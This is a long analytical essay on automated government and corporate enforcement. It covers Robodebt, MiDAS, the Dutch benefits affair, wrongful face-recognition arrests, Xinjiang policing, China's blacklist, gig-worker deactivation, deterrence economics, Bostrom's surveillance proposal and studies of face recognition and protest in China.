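Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Robodebt scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Someone who appealed could get her own debt cancelled, but the department kept calculating everyone else's debts the same way. When the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, investigated the scheme in 2017, two departments deceived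 his office about the scheme's legality.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. A class action added about A$112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 claimants will share it, which comes to an average of A$3,800 each. Claimants who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait twelve years for full compensation.

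### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher penalties. Between October 2013 and the summer of 2015, its fraud system, MiDAS, compared workers' claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the worker an online questionnaire and allowed about ten days for a reply. Many workers had stopped checking their accounts because they were back at work, and the system could treat a missing reply as fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

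The state later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone, or roughly 34,000, were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), criticised the model for using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and said officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The model was only one source of suspicion, and many families got into trouble because inspectors were investigating their childcare agency.

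The families were ruined mostly by the rule that officials applied afterwards, which let them demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. If officials judged the parent grossly negligent, they also refused a normal repayment plan. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

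Robodebt needed nothing more advanced than a spreadsheet, and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, so neither was a failure of machine learning. A language model that could read the kitchen hand's payslips might even have caught the error. But both schemes show what happens when an agency can accuse people at almost no cost and makes them prove their innocence, and an agency could use a better classifier in the same procedure. Machine learning also makes some errors harder to contest. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that averaging was wrong in the kitchen hand's case, but a Dutch parent could hardly dispute a risk score that the official could not explain.

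### Arrests after a face match

When detectives search a database for a suspect's face, the top match may be an innocent lookalike. A bigger database makes a close lookalike more likely, and Florida's database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman, is suing Florida police over his arrest following a face recognition search. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which presents his side, alleges that the software listed him as a possible match to a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to the town. An officer put his photograph in a line-up, and a witness who had not seen the crime picked him out. In the warrant application, the officer left out number-plate records suggesting that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time. Dillon spent a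 night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to get out and faced months of prosecution before the state dropped the charges.

The ACLU's lawyers explain why the line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. The software selects an innocent man because he resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs to resemble him rather than the culprit, so those people will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who honestly picks the closest face will therefore usually pick him. The lawyers count 15 publicly known cases in the United States in which police arrested the wrong person after a false face match. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the person the software had matched from a set of photographs.

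Fifteen is small compared with the number of searches police run, but nobody knows the true error rate. The count leaves out people who never learned that a face match led to their arrest. In a Cleveland murder case, for example, police concealed their use of face recognition from the judge who issued a search warrant, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

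The harm from a false match depends heavily on how quickly someone checks it. Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail after officers in Jacksonville, Florida, relied on a false match. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a father who lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter under a court order. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report survived.

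On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

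The ruling leaves open what counts as corroboration, so a detective in another case could cite a line-up, even though it may only repeat the software's mistake. Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. Internal policies are weaker safeguards, since both Kilmer's department and the one that arrested Dillon already had written rules treating face matches only as leads. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) covers a similar dispute in Nevada that depends on whether officers had been taught to handle matches properly.

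### Visas, detention camps and blacklists

Foreign students in the United States have weaker protection than people facing arrest, who have access to a judge. The government can revoke a student's visa first and leave the student to contest it afterwards.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department had started a programme called "Catch and Revoke". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the department planned to use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas's attack on Israel. The department has not published an error rate for the software or said how many revocations began with an AI flag.

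Court evidence shows that people also did much of the selecting. In a 2025 trial over the deportation of pro-Palestinian academics, a senior homeland security official testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. The judge ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for protected speech. AI's role in the campaign against these students is not well documented.

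A cruder automated check that spring had clearer effects. Immigration officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through a police database and got about 6,400 matches. Officials then terminated thousands of students' immigration records, some over a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. The government restored the records after dozens of judges intervened.

In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, people had no comparable route to a judge. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app. Many of the app's rules were simple if-then conditions, and it directed officers to investigate people for using an unusual amount of electricity, driving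 a car registered to someone else, or having WhatsApp or certain other software on their phones.

Police documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and published in 2019 show that the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. About two-thirds of the people flagged that week were therefore detained, most of them without a trial. More accurate software would not have protected them, because the rules treated lawful behaviour, such as having WhatsApp on a phone, as grounds for suspicion.

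China has no national social credit score, although foreign accounts often describe something like the Xinjiang platform for the whole country, with a score for every citizen. Some cities have tried points schemes, but many were voluntary and had little effect. The best-documented penalties come from a blacklist that China's Supreme People's Court has run since 2013, mainly for people who fail to make court-ordered payments. Among other restrictions, people on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked about 27 million plane ticket purchases and 6 million rail ticket purchases.

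The blacklist contains names and identity numbers, and checking a booking against it takes no AI. A court hears the underlying case before anyone is listed, so the creditor has to prove something, and people can get off the list by paying. The list can still include critics of the government. The journalist Liu Hu, who had lost a defamation case, discovered in 2017 that he could not book a flight. The blacklist also automates the penalty, because the booking software blocks the sale and no officer has to stop anyone at the airport.

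### Workers and their accounts

Companies automate penalties too, and employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone without proving fault. Documents that The Verge published in 2019 show that over roughly a year, Amazon dismissed about 300 workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity. The company's software tracked each worker's pace and time away from the task, and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said managers could override the system.

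Deactivation, in which the company closes a worker's account, is the equivalent of dismissal for drivers and couriers who find work through an app. The worker immediately loses all income from the app, but the company can usually give the next job to someone else, so it loses almost no money when an appeal is slow.

Uber told a Dutch court that its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review had been little more than symbolic, and that the drivers were entitled to an explanation under European data protection law. A newer European Union law on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also gives workers the right to request a review and receive an answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into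 national law.

### Whether a human check corrects errors

Rules like these depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a version of this assumption in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored the instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that pointed out events and some without. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, most students did it, even though they had been told that the gauges were fully reliable and the aid was not.

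Students in a simulator have little at stake, and later experiments with officials are less discouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, though, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them wary.

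Officials can also catch bad scores in real work. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records.

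Reviewers can correct errors if they have other information, time to use it and permission to disagree, but mostly cannot if they see only the software's output. This probably explains much of the difference between studies of human review. Face matching is hard even for specialists. The ACLU's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated tasks. Comparing the picture with the suspect in person is a better check, but police may do it too late. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that Detroit police held Robert Williams overnight before they showed him the shop's footage of the thief and he told them it was not him.

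A weak human check may have reduced errors in Michigan. The state reviewed 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone and 22,589 in which staff had some part. Of the findings involving staff, 44% were wrong, which is about half the error rate of the software alone but still very high. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference may overstate or understate how much they helped.

### The case for automated decisions

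Defenders of automated decisions can fairly point out that people make mistakes too. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly two-thirds of the American convictions that the Innocence Project helped overturn with DNA evidence, and most of those convictions predate police use of face recognition. Judges also make avoidable mistakes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York bail cases to predict which defendants would miss court or commit another crime. In their simulation, following its predictions could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime.

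Letting people override a good algorithm can lead to worse decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, so a general rule that humans should or shouldn't have the final say would be wrong for some judges.

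Automated decisions are also easier to inspect. An auditor can run the same file through a program twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, but can't do this with a human official. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police requires agencies to keep a record of every face recognition examination. Good records also make it possible to correct many errors at once. Once the Australian government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and cancel them together. If hundreds of officials had each made their own errors, the government would have had to reopen the files one at a time.

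But Australia also had those records while it was collecting the debts. They helped only when outsiders could use them, and the departments kept vital information from the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider a body to audit them. Services Australia reports that the government has accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

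One of the recommendations is that officials should not start or continue collecting a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to. The agency would then have to answer the appeal before it could collect, which would give it a reason to answer quickly and send fewer weak claims, even if no one audited it.

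## What near-complete enforcement does to law and freedom

Robodebt penalised people who had broken no rule. But most adults do break rules, usually small ones, and usually go unpunished. Legislators set many of today's penalties when police caught only a small fraction of offenders. Software that catches nearly all offenders changes the effect of those penalties, even if it never makes a mistake.

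### A fixed fine and a rising chance of paying it

The standard model of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, what matters is:

expected penalty = chance of capture and conviction (*p*) × size of the penalty (*f*)

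Suppose a courier saves £5 worth of time whenever she parks on a double yellow line, and the fine is £100. If wardens catch 1% of offenders, the expected penalty is £1, so she parks there. The city then installs cameras that catch 90%, and the expected penalty rises to £90. No legislature voted for this ninetyfold increase, although the city council may have voted for the cameras. To keep the expected penalty at £1, legislators would have to cut the fine to about £1.11.

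Perhaps £1 was too low, and everyone stuck behind her van is better off. Becker put the general question as "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?" His answer was whatever number minimises the total loss to society:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

*O* is the number of offences, which falls as *p* or *f* rises. *D* is the net harm they do, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of the punishments. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because somebody else receives the money. For prison, *b* is more than one, because taxpayers also pay for the guards.

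Raising *p* used to cost far more than raising *f*, since wages made up 85% to 90% of police costs. If offenders cared only about *p* × *f*, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few severely. Becker thought this saving helped explain the harsh sentences of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. AI makes raising *p* cheap, so the same reasoning now favours milder penalties. A government could deter as many people as before with small, near-certain fines, and ruin fewer of those it catches. But it doesn't have to lower penalties. Fines bring in revenue, and a politician who proposes cutting the penalty for speeding probably won't gain much support.

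### Nearly everyone on file

Suppose a man breaks minor rules 50 times a year. He drives slightly too fast, crosses against the light and puts the wrong things in the recycling. If each offence has the same independent chance *p* of ending up in a database, then:

chance of at least one record in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^50

| Share of offences recorded | On file after one year | On file after five years |
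|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | practically certain | practically certain |

Even a system that detects few violations will have one on record for nearly everybody if the operator keeps the records long enough, so limiting how long records are kept may protect people more than limiting cameras.

No office can pursue all these cases by hand. *The right to break the law* (Custers, 2023) notes that licence-plate readers already produce so many hits that officers often switch them off. Someone therefore has to choose which cases to pursue. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults whose enforcement office can handle 500 cases a year, random selection would give each resident a 0.5% annual risk of being pursued. If the official in charge instead targets the 500 members of a tenants' union that has been annoying the mayor, he will find true charges to bring against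 almost all of them. Tokson points out that in the United States a minor charge can also lead to more evidence, because an arrest lets police search the person, the car and, to a limited extent, the home.

Judges can't easily stop this, because each of them sees one guilty defendant and one lawful fine. A defendant can argue that others did the same and went unpunished, but American courts require evidence that officials spared similar people for a discriminatory reason, and the officials usually hold that evidence. The official also dominates, in Pettit's sense, the other 99,500 residents, including those he never contacts, because he could pick any of them next year.

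Fining everyone automatically would remove the official's choice, but then everyone in town would face the same £90 as the courier. Legislators could avoid both problems by repealing petty rules and cutting fines, and one might expect them to once their own children were caught too.

*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* is a law-review essay written as a speech from 2031, whose fictional speaker helped to build a machine that reports almost every crime. He admits that he expected such a softening of the law and was wrong. The people the machine named were too disgraced to lobby for repeal, and the well-connected sought mercy for themselves instead of a change in the law. Then offending fell far enough for the courts to cope. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but each step is believable. Hawaii's experience with speed cameras, which a post on TeachPrivacy discusses, went differently. Drivers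 were furious and the state dropped the scheme within months, but even there the speed limits stayed.

### Breaking a law before changing it

Some critics object to near-complete enforcement even when it treats everyone equally. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike made their case in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013). Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy law had in effect made homosexuality a crime. Marlinspike argued that if the police had caught and jailed every offender, few voters would have known a gay couple, and voters would have had little reason to change their minds. He made a similar argument about marijuana in Washington and Colorado.

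The 2026 Schneier on Security essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* divides such reforms into stages. At first the conduct is illegal and people think it is wrong. Later they think it is acceptable although it is still illegal, and finally they legalise it. People come to accept the conduct only if some of them break the law and show that no harm follows.

History supports this only in part, because some reformers wanted the police to notice them. Rosa Parks's arrest in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat set off the Montgomery bus boycott, and a camera that identified her instantly would have made no difference. In Connecticut, weak enforcement protected a bad law. The US Supreme Court declined in 1961 to rule on the state's ban on contraception, partly because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold then opened a birth-control clinic, got herself arrested and won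 her case in 1965.

Open disobedience fails when technology makes the offence impossible. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) gives the examples of a Rosa Parks who never reaches the front of the bus and a Henry David Thoreau whose tax is deducted directly from his pay. (Thoreau went to jail for refusing to pay a tax to a government that allowed slavery.) Custers mentions drones whose software will not let them fly near an airport. Nobody can become a martyr by defying that software, and it may be unclear whom to sue.

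Gay relationships fit Marlinspike's argument much better. For decades, people could lose their jobs and families if they were exposed, so few could risk arrest for the cause. Schneier on Security's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) argues that public action won the change, but that people first needed privacy to experiment, find one another and organise. Even the very public Montgomery bus boycott began with a teacher, Jo Ann Robinson, quietly copying tens of thousands of leaflets overnight.

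Officials can also let a law die by ignoring it. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them, according to Custers. He compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation, which gives a species variety to select from. He accepts that most mutations do no good, and the same is true of most crimes. Gaps in enforcement can also do harm, as when police for generations treated wife-beating as a private matter. The argument from disobedience therefore works well for conduct between willing adults and badly for offences with a victim. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, a student note in the Connecticut Law Review, proposes giving the idea legal force by reading the Fourth Amendment, the American rule against unreasonable searches, as protecting room for some lawbreaking as well as the privacy of the innocent.

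### Excuses and discretion

Custers gives the example of a man who drives too fast because his wife is in labour beside him. A traffic officer would wave him on, but a speed camera fines him, and he has to ask a court to cancel the fine. Police can decide what to investigate, and in many countries prosecutors can drop a case that isn't worth pursuing. Staff shortages used to force them to make such choices. Once software has logged every offence, ignoring even a trivial one becomes harder to justify.

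But an officer can also use discretion to let his cousin off, and the official who went after the tenants' union was using it too. Losing discretion is a loss mainly where officials would have used it well, and a written exception can sometimes achieve the same result more fairly. For example, the form that comes with a speeding fine could let anyone claim a medical emergency. Software could read the claims, though someone would still have to check which were true.

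Automation also moves discretion from individual officers to the people who set the system's rules. A decision that cameras will ignore drivers less than 10% over the limit replaces thousands of judgements by officers at the roadside. A single rule may be fairer, and it is certainly easier to publish, but it also gives a few people more control over how everyone is treated than any chief constable had before.

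Some legal scholars would go further and tailor the rules to each person and situation. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett describe a "microdirective", such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, objects that citizens who each faced private rules could not compare their treatment or protest together. That seems right, and it would make selective enforcement very hard to detect. He also fears that people who merely follow instructions will lose the ability to judge whether a rule is good. This is possible, but he offers no measurements. He grants that it would be hard to object to a car that won't start for a drunk driver, and he treats the problem as a matter of degree.

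### Scores that mix honesty with loyalty

A government may be able to discipline people without fining or arresting anyone. Tirole (2020), in *Digital Dystopia*, built an economic model in which its only tool is a public score for each citizen. Each person makes two choices. She sets *a* to 1 if she treats others well and 0 if she doesn't, and sets *b* to 1 if she toes the government's line and 0 if she dissents. In the version where people deal mostly with strangers, her payoff is:

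(*v* × *e* − *c*) × *a* + *ν* × (her reputation for decency) − *θ* × *b*

In the model, a person gives up *c* to treat someone else well, which does the other person *e* worth of good. *v* is how much she cares about doing that good, *ν* is the weight she puts on her reputation with future partners, and *θ* is the psychological burden of conforming. The model assumes that strangers want to know whether she is decent and don't care about her politics.

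Suppose a good score is worth 10 to a citizen, the burden of behaving decently is 4 on balance, and the burden of conforming politically is 3. If the government publishes separate scores for decency and political loyalty, she behaves decently because the reward exceeds the burden, but she dissents because nobody rewards a good loyalty score. If it publishes a single score that is good only when she is both decent and loyal, she conforms, because the reward of 10 exceeds the combined burden of 7. Combining the scores turns her neighbours' interest in honest dealing into pressure to obey, without any police involvement.

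A neighbour for whom the burden of conforming is 8 gives up on the score, since his total burden of 12 exceeds the 10 that a good score is worth to him. He then stops behaving decently too, because decency alone no longer earns him anything. A bad score becomes weaker evidence of bad character, since its owner may be an honest dissenter, and this makes a good score worth less to everyone. Under Tirole's conditions, both dissent and decent behaviour therefore decline. Only a government autocratic enough to place a high value on conformity would accept less decent behaviour in exchange for less dissent.

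The scheme is also fragile. A private company could publish ratings of decency alone, and people would use those instead, so the government needs a monopoly on scores. It must also publish how it calculates them, because if officials simply marked down their critics, the score would not show who is honest and people would ignore it. The scheme is weaker in a close-knit village, where everyone already knows who is honest. In the version of the paper published in 2021, Tirole concludes that bundling works best where social ties are weak and people are politically docile. Basing a person's score partly on who her friends are adds to the pressure, because others then avoid dissidents to protect themselves, but it also wrecks friendships.

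Tirole calls this an exercise in "(social) science fiction", and China, which prompted the paper, has not built the national score that many people then expected. But bundling already happens. He notes that Booking.com's default ranking of hotels reflects guests' ratings but also whether the hotel pays the company's fees on time, which doesn't matter to a guest. He also shows that a private platform could use bundling to influence politicians, by making their public image depend partly on favours to the platform.

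### The case for catching more offenders

Imperfect enforcement is uneven. Police find drugs more easily on street corners than on private estates, so a law that everyone breaks can end up being enforced mainly against the poor. The fictional speaker in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* uses this point to argue for his machine. He also makes a harder argument about victims, which anyone who defends imperfect enforcement of the law against rape has to answer. The machine could be set to detect only one crime in three to preserve a little freedom, but he asks his audience to imagine "explaining that lottery to victims".

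Complete records can also clear the innocent, as number-plate data might have done for Robert Dillon in Florida.

Automation could prevent some violence by the police themselves. *Ideal enforcement*, an essay on self-driving cars, points out that cars programmed never to speed would do away with speeding tickets and the roadside encounters that come with them, and that even a modest number of such cars might calm the human drivers around them. Roadside encounters can be deadly. The New York Times counted more than 400 drivers and passengers whom American police killed over five years although they held no gun or knife and were not fleeing a violent crime. Sending fines by post also avoids the risk of a roadside shooting. When police send a machine, Tokson argues, courts should forbid it to use deadly force to defend itself, since it has no life to protect and feels no fear.

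These are good arguments for catching more people who hurt others and for replacing traffic stops with letters, but weaker ones for a general system of enforcement. A £100 fine that a surgeon barely notices can cost a cleaner a day and a half's pay, and a city can still put most of its cameras in the cleaner's neighbourhood. Limits on such a system may also be hard to maintain. In the story, the machine's role expands even though nobody makes an unreasonable request. It starts with murder, rape and terrorism, and adds other serious felonies after a financial scandal. Then people accused of minor offences ask it to prove their innocence, and eventually it reports nearly everything.

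### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives a reason for surveillance that has little to do with ordinary crime. Atomic bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Some people would be willing to do it even if it killed them. No value of *f* would deter them, and punishment afterwards would come too late, so the state would have to stop them before they acted.

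He hypothesises that technology will eventually reach a level at which civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world gains far stronger policing, far stronger global governance, or both. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of the world economy for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

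He then describes what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of the world's income.

The tags would have to work extremely well. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the system stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be destroyed. With a false alert rate of one in 10,000, the system would also flag some 800,000 innocent people, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public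 might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Bostrom warns that waiting until such a technology appears might leave governments only hours or days to build a system that would take years. They could instead build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and letting each official see only what the task requires. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the risk.

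Even if he is right about the danger, his argument covers very little of what governments now monitor. It supports being able to stop acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, but not catching jaywalkers or marijuana smokers. Yet a tag that can detect a bomb also records every conversation, so whether the system is used only against such extreme acts would depend entirely on the people who run it.

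Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that oppression may create the people Bostrom fears. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect might matter little by Bostrom's reckoning. He estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one user or thousands to devastate the world. Doubling their number should raise the risk by a similarly small amount.

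Ćirković's other proposal is more useful. He wants researchers to map which technologies are dangerous before anyone invents them, so that governments can watch those instead of everybody. Such a map would never be complete, and it would not help against a bomb made of glass and batteries, but real dangers often depend on something scarcer. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. This arrangement would not require anyone to wear a camera.

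## Whether AI surveillance reduces speech and protest

Critics of near-complete enforcement, such as Marlinspike, assume that people will speak, meet and protest less if they think someone is watching them. Some surely will, but if only a few timid people do, this deterrence gives a government little power. Police can also use surveillance to reduce protest without frightening anybody, by identifying whom to detain before a march begins. The two effects are easy to confuse because both result in fewer people protesting.

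### Face recognition and unrest in China

In the first large test, *AI-tocracy*, four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) asked whether police purchases of face recognition had helped the Chinese authorities suppress unrest.

The economists took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that uses software to log events described in news reports from around the world. It held 9,267 episodes in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott something. The economists then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and face recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the province's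 entire population.

Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a figure varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. In other words, 18.5 more episodes of unrest led to about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. The average prefecture had only 2.4 recorded episodes a quarter, but the standard deviation was large because a few prefectures had very many. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose, by about 0.43 standard deviations.

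It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so the prefectures with the most of it could easily have the most unrest even if the technology reduces it. The economists therefore used the weather, because it affects unrest and no police purchase can change it.

They took 18 measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, and had an algorithm pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Its top choice was thunder on a day when unrest broke out somewhere else in China. Weather on its own predicted little, since on most days nobody in a given city is planning to protest. But when people in many cities are angry at once, local weather can affect where they act on it. If police AI works, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it in prefectures that already have a lot of AI. The model was:

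unrest = *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × AI × weather + adjustments

"AI" is the face recognition that the police had bought by the end of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The adjustments remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. The estimate of *β*₂ was 0.92, so where police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. The estimate of *β*₃ was −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduced that rise by a quarter, to 0.69.

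| What the police had bought | Rise in unrest with an average amount | Rise with one standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Face recognition together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |

Beraja and colleagues describe the second reduction as one half, although their estimates imply rather more. Cameras alone had no such effect, which makes sense because police can do little with footage of a crowd if they cannot identify the people in it.

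A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people and assigning a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest, an AI company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for shops and other commercial customers. The economists argue that autocracy and AI can therefore strengthen each other, since the government's demand for control funds better AI, which then increases its control.

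### How far to trust the Chinese result

GDELT counts only events that news organisations report. If officials who buy face recognition also put more pressure on local journalists, recorded unrest could fall while actual unrest stayed the same. The economists got similar results when they looked at protests, demands and threats separately. Censors probably don't treat all three alike, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

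A bigger problem is that nobody assigned AI to prefectures at random. Perhaps the police forces that bought the most AI also recruited more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked several explanations of this kind. Purchases of face recognition by public hospitals, schools and banks did not clearly weaken the effect of the weather, so the result does not simply reflect some local governments' liking for new technology. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion did not explain it either. But police forces that were modernising in other ways at the same time could still have produced the pattern.

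The estimates are also imprecise. The basic estimate of −0.23 is statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, and its margin of error runs from almost no effect to cutting the weather's influence in half. With some other adjustments, such as for population, the estimate is significant at the 5% level. There is stronger evidence that face recognition and cameras together have some effect, but its size is just as uncertain. They could remove anywhere from about an eighth of the weather's influence to all of it.

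Unrest can become less responsive to the weather without falling much overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) notes that the economists admit they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. They also warn readers not to conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

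Protest has not stopped in mainland China. In November 2022, demonstrators there held blank sheets of paper in front of their masked faces, as Loucaides recounts in *The changing face of protest*, a 2024 report for the magazine Rest of World. However, the economists' data end in 2020. The study may understate what current systems can do, because face recognition has improved a great deal since then and language models can now read what people write.

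### A second test in China

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, covers 136,330 protests with known locations, about fifteen times as many events as GDELT recorded. Image recognition software searched 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 places for cameras.

Cities whose authorities had bought face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras seemed to reduce protest in the most heavily watched spots, but only within 200 metres, and some protests may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away. The paper's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, whereas face recognition lets police find organisers before a crowd forms.

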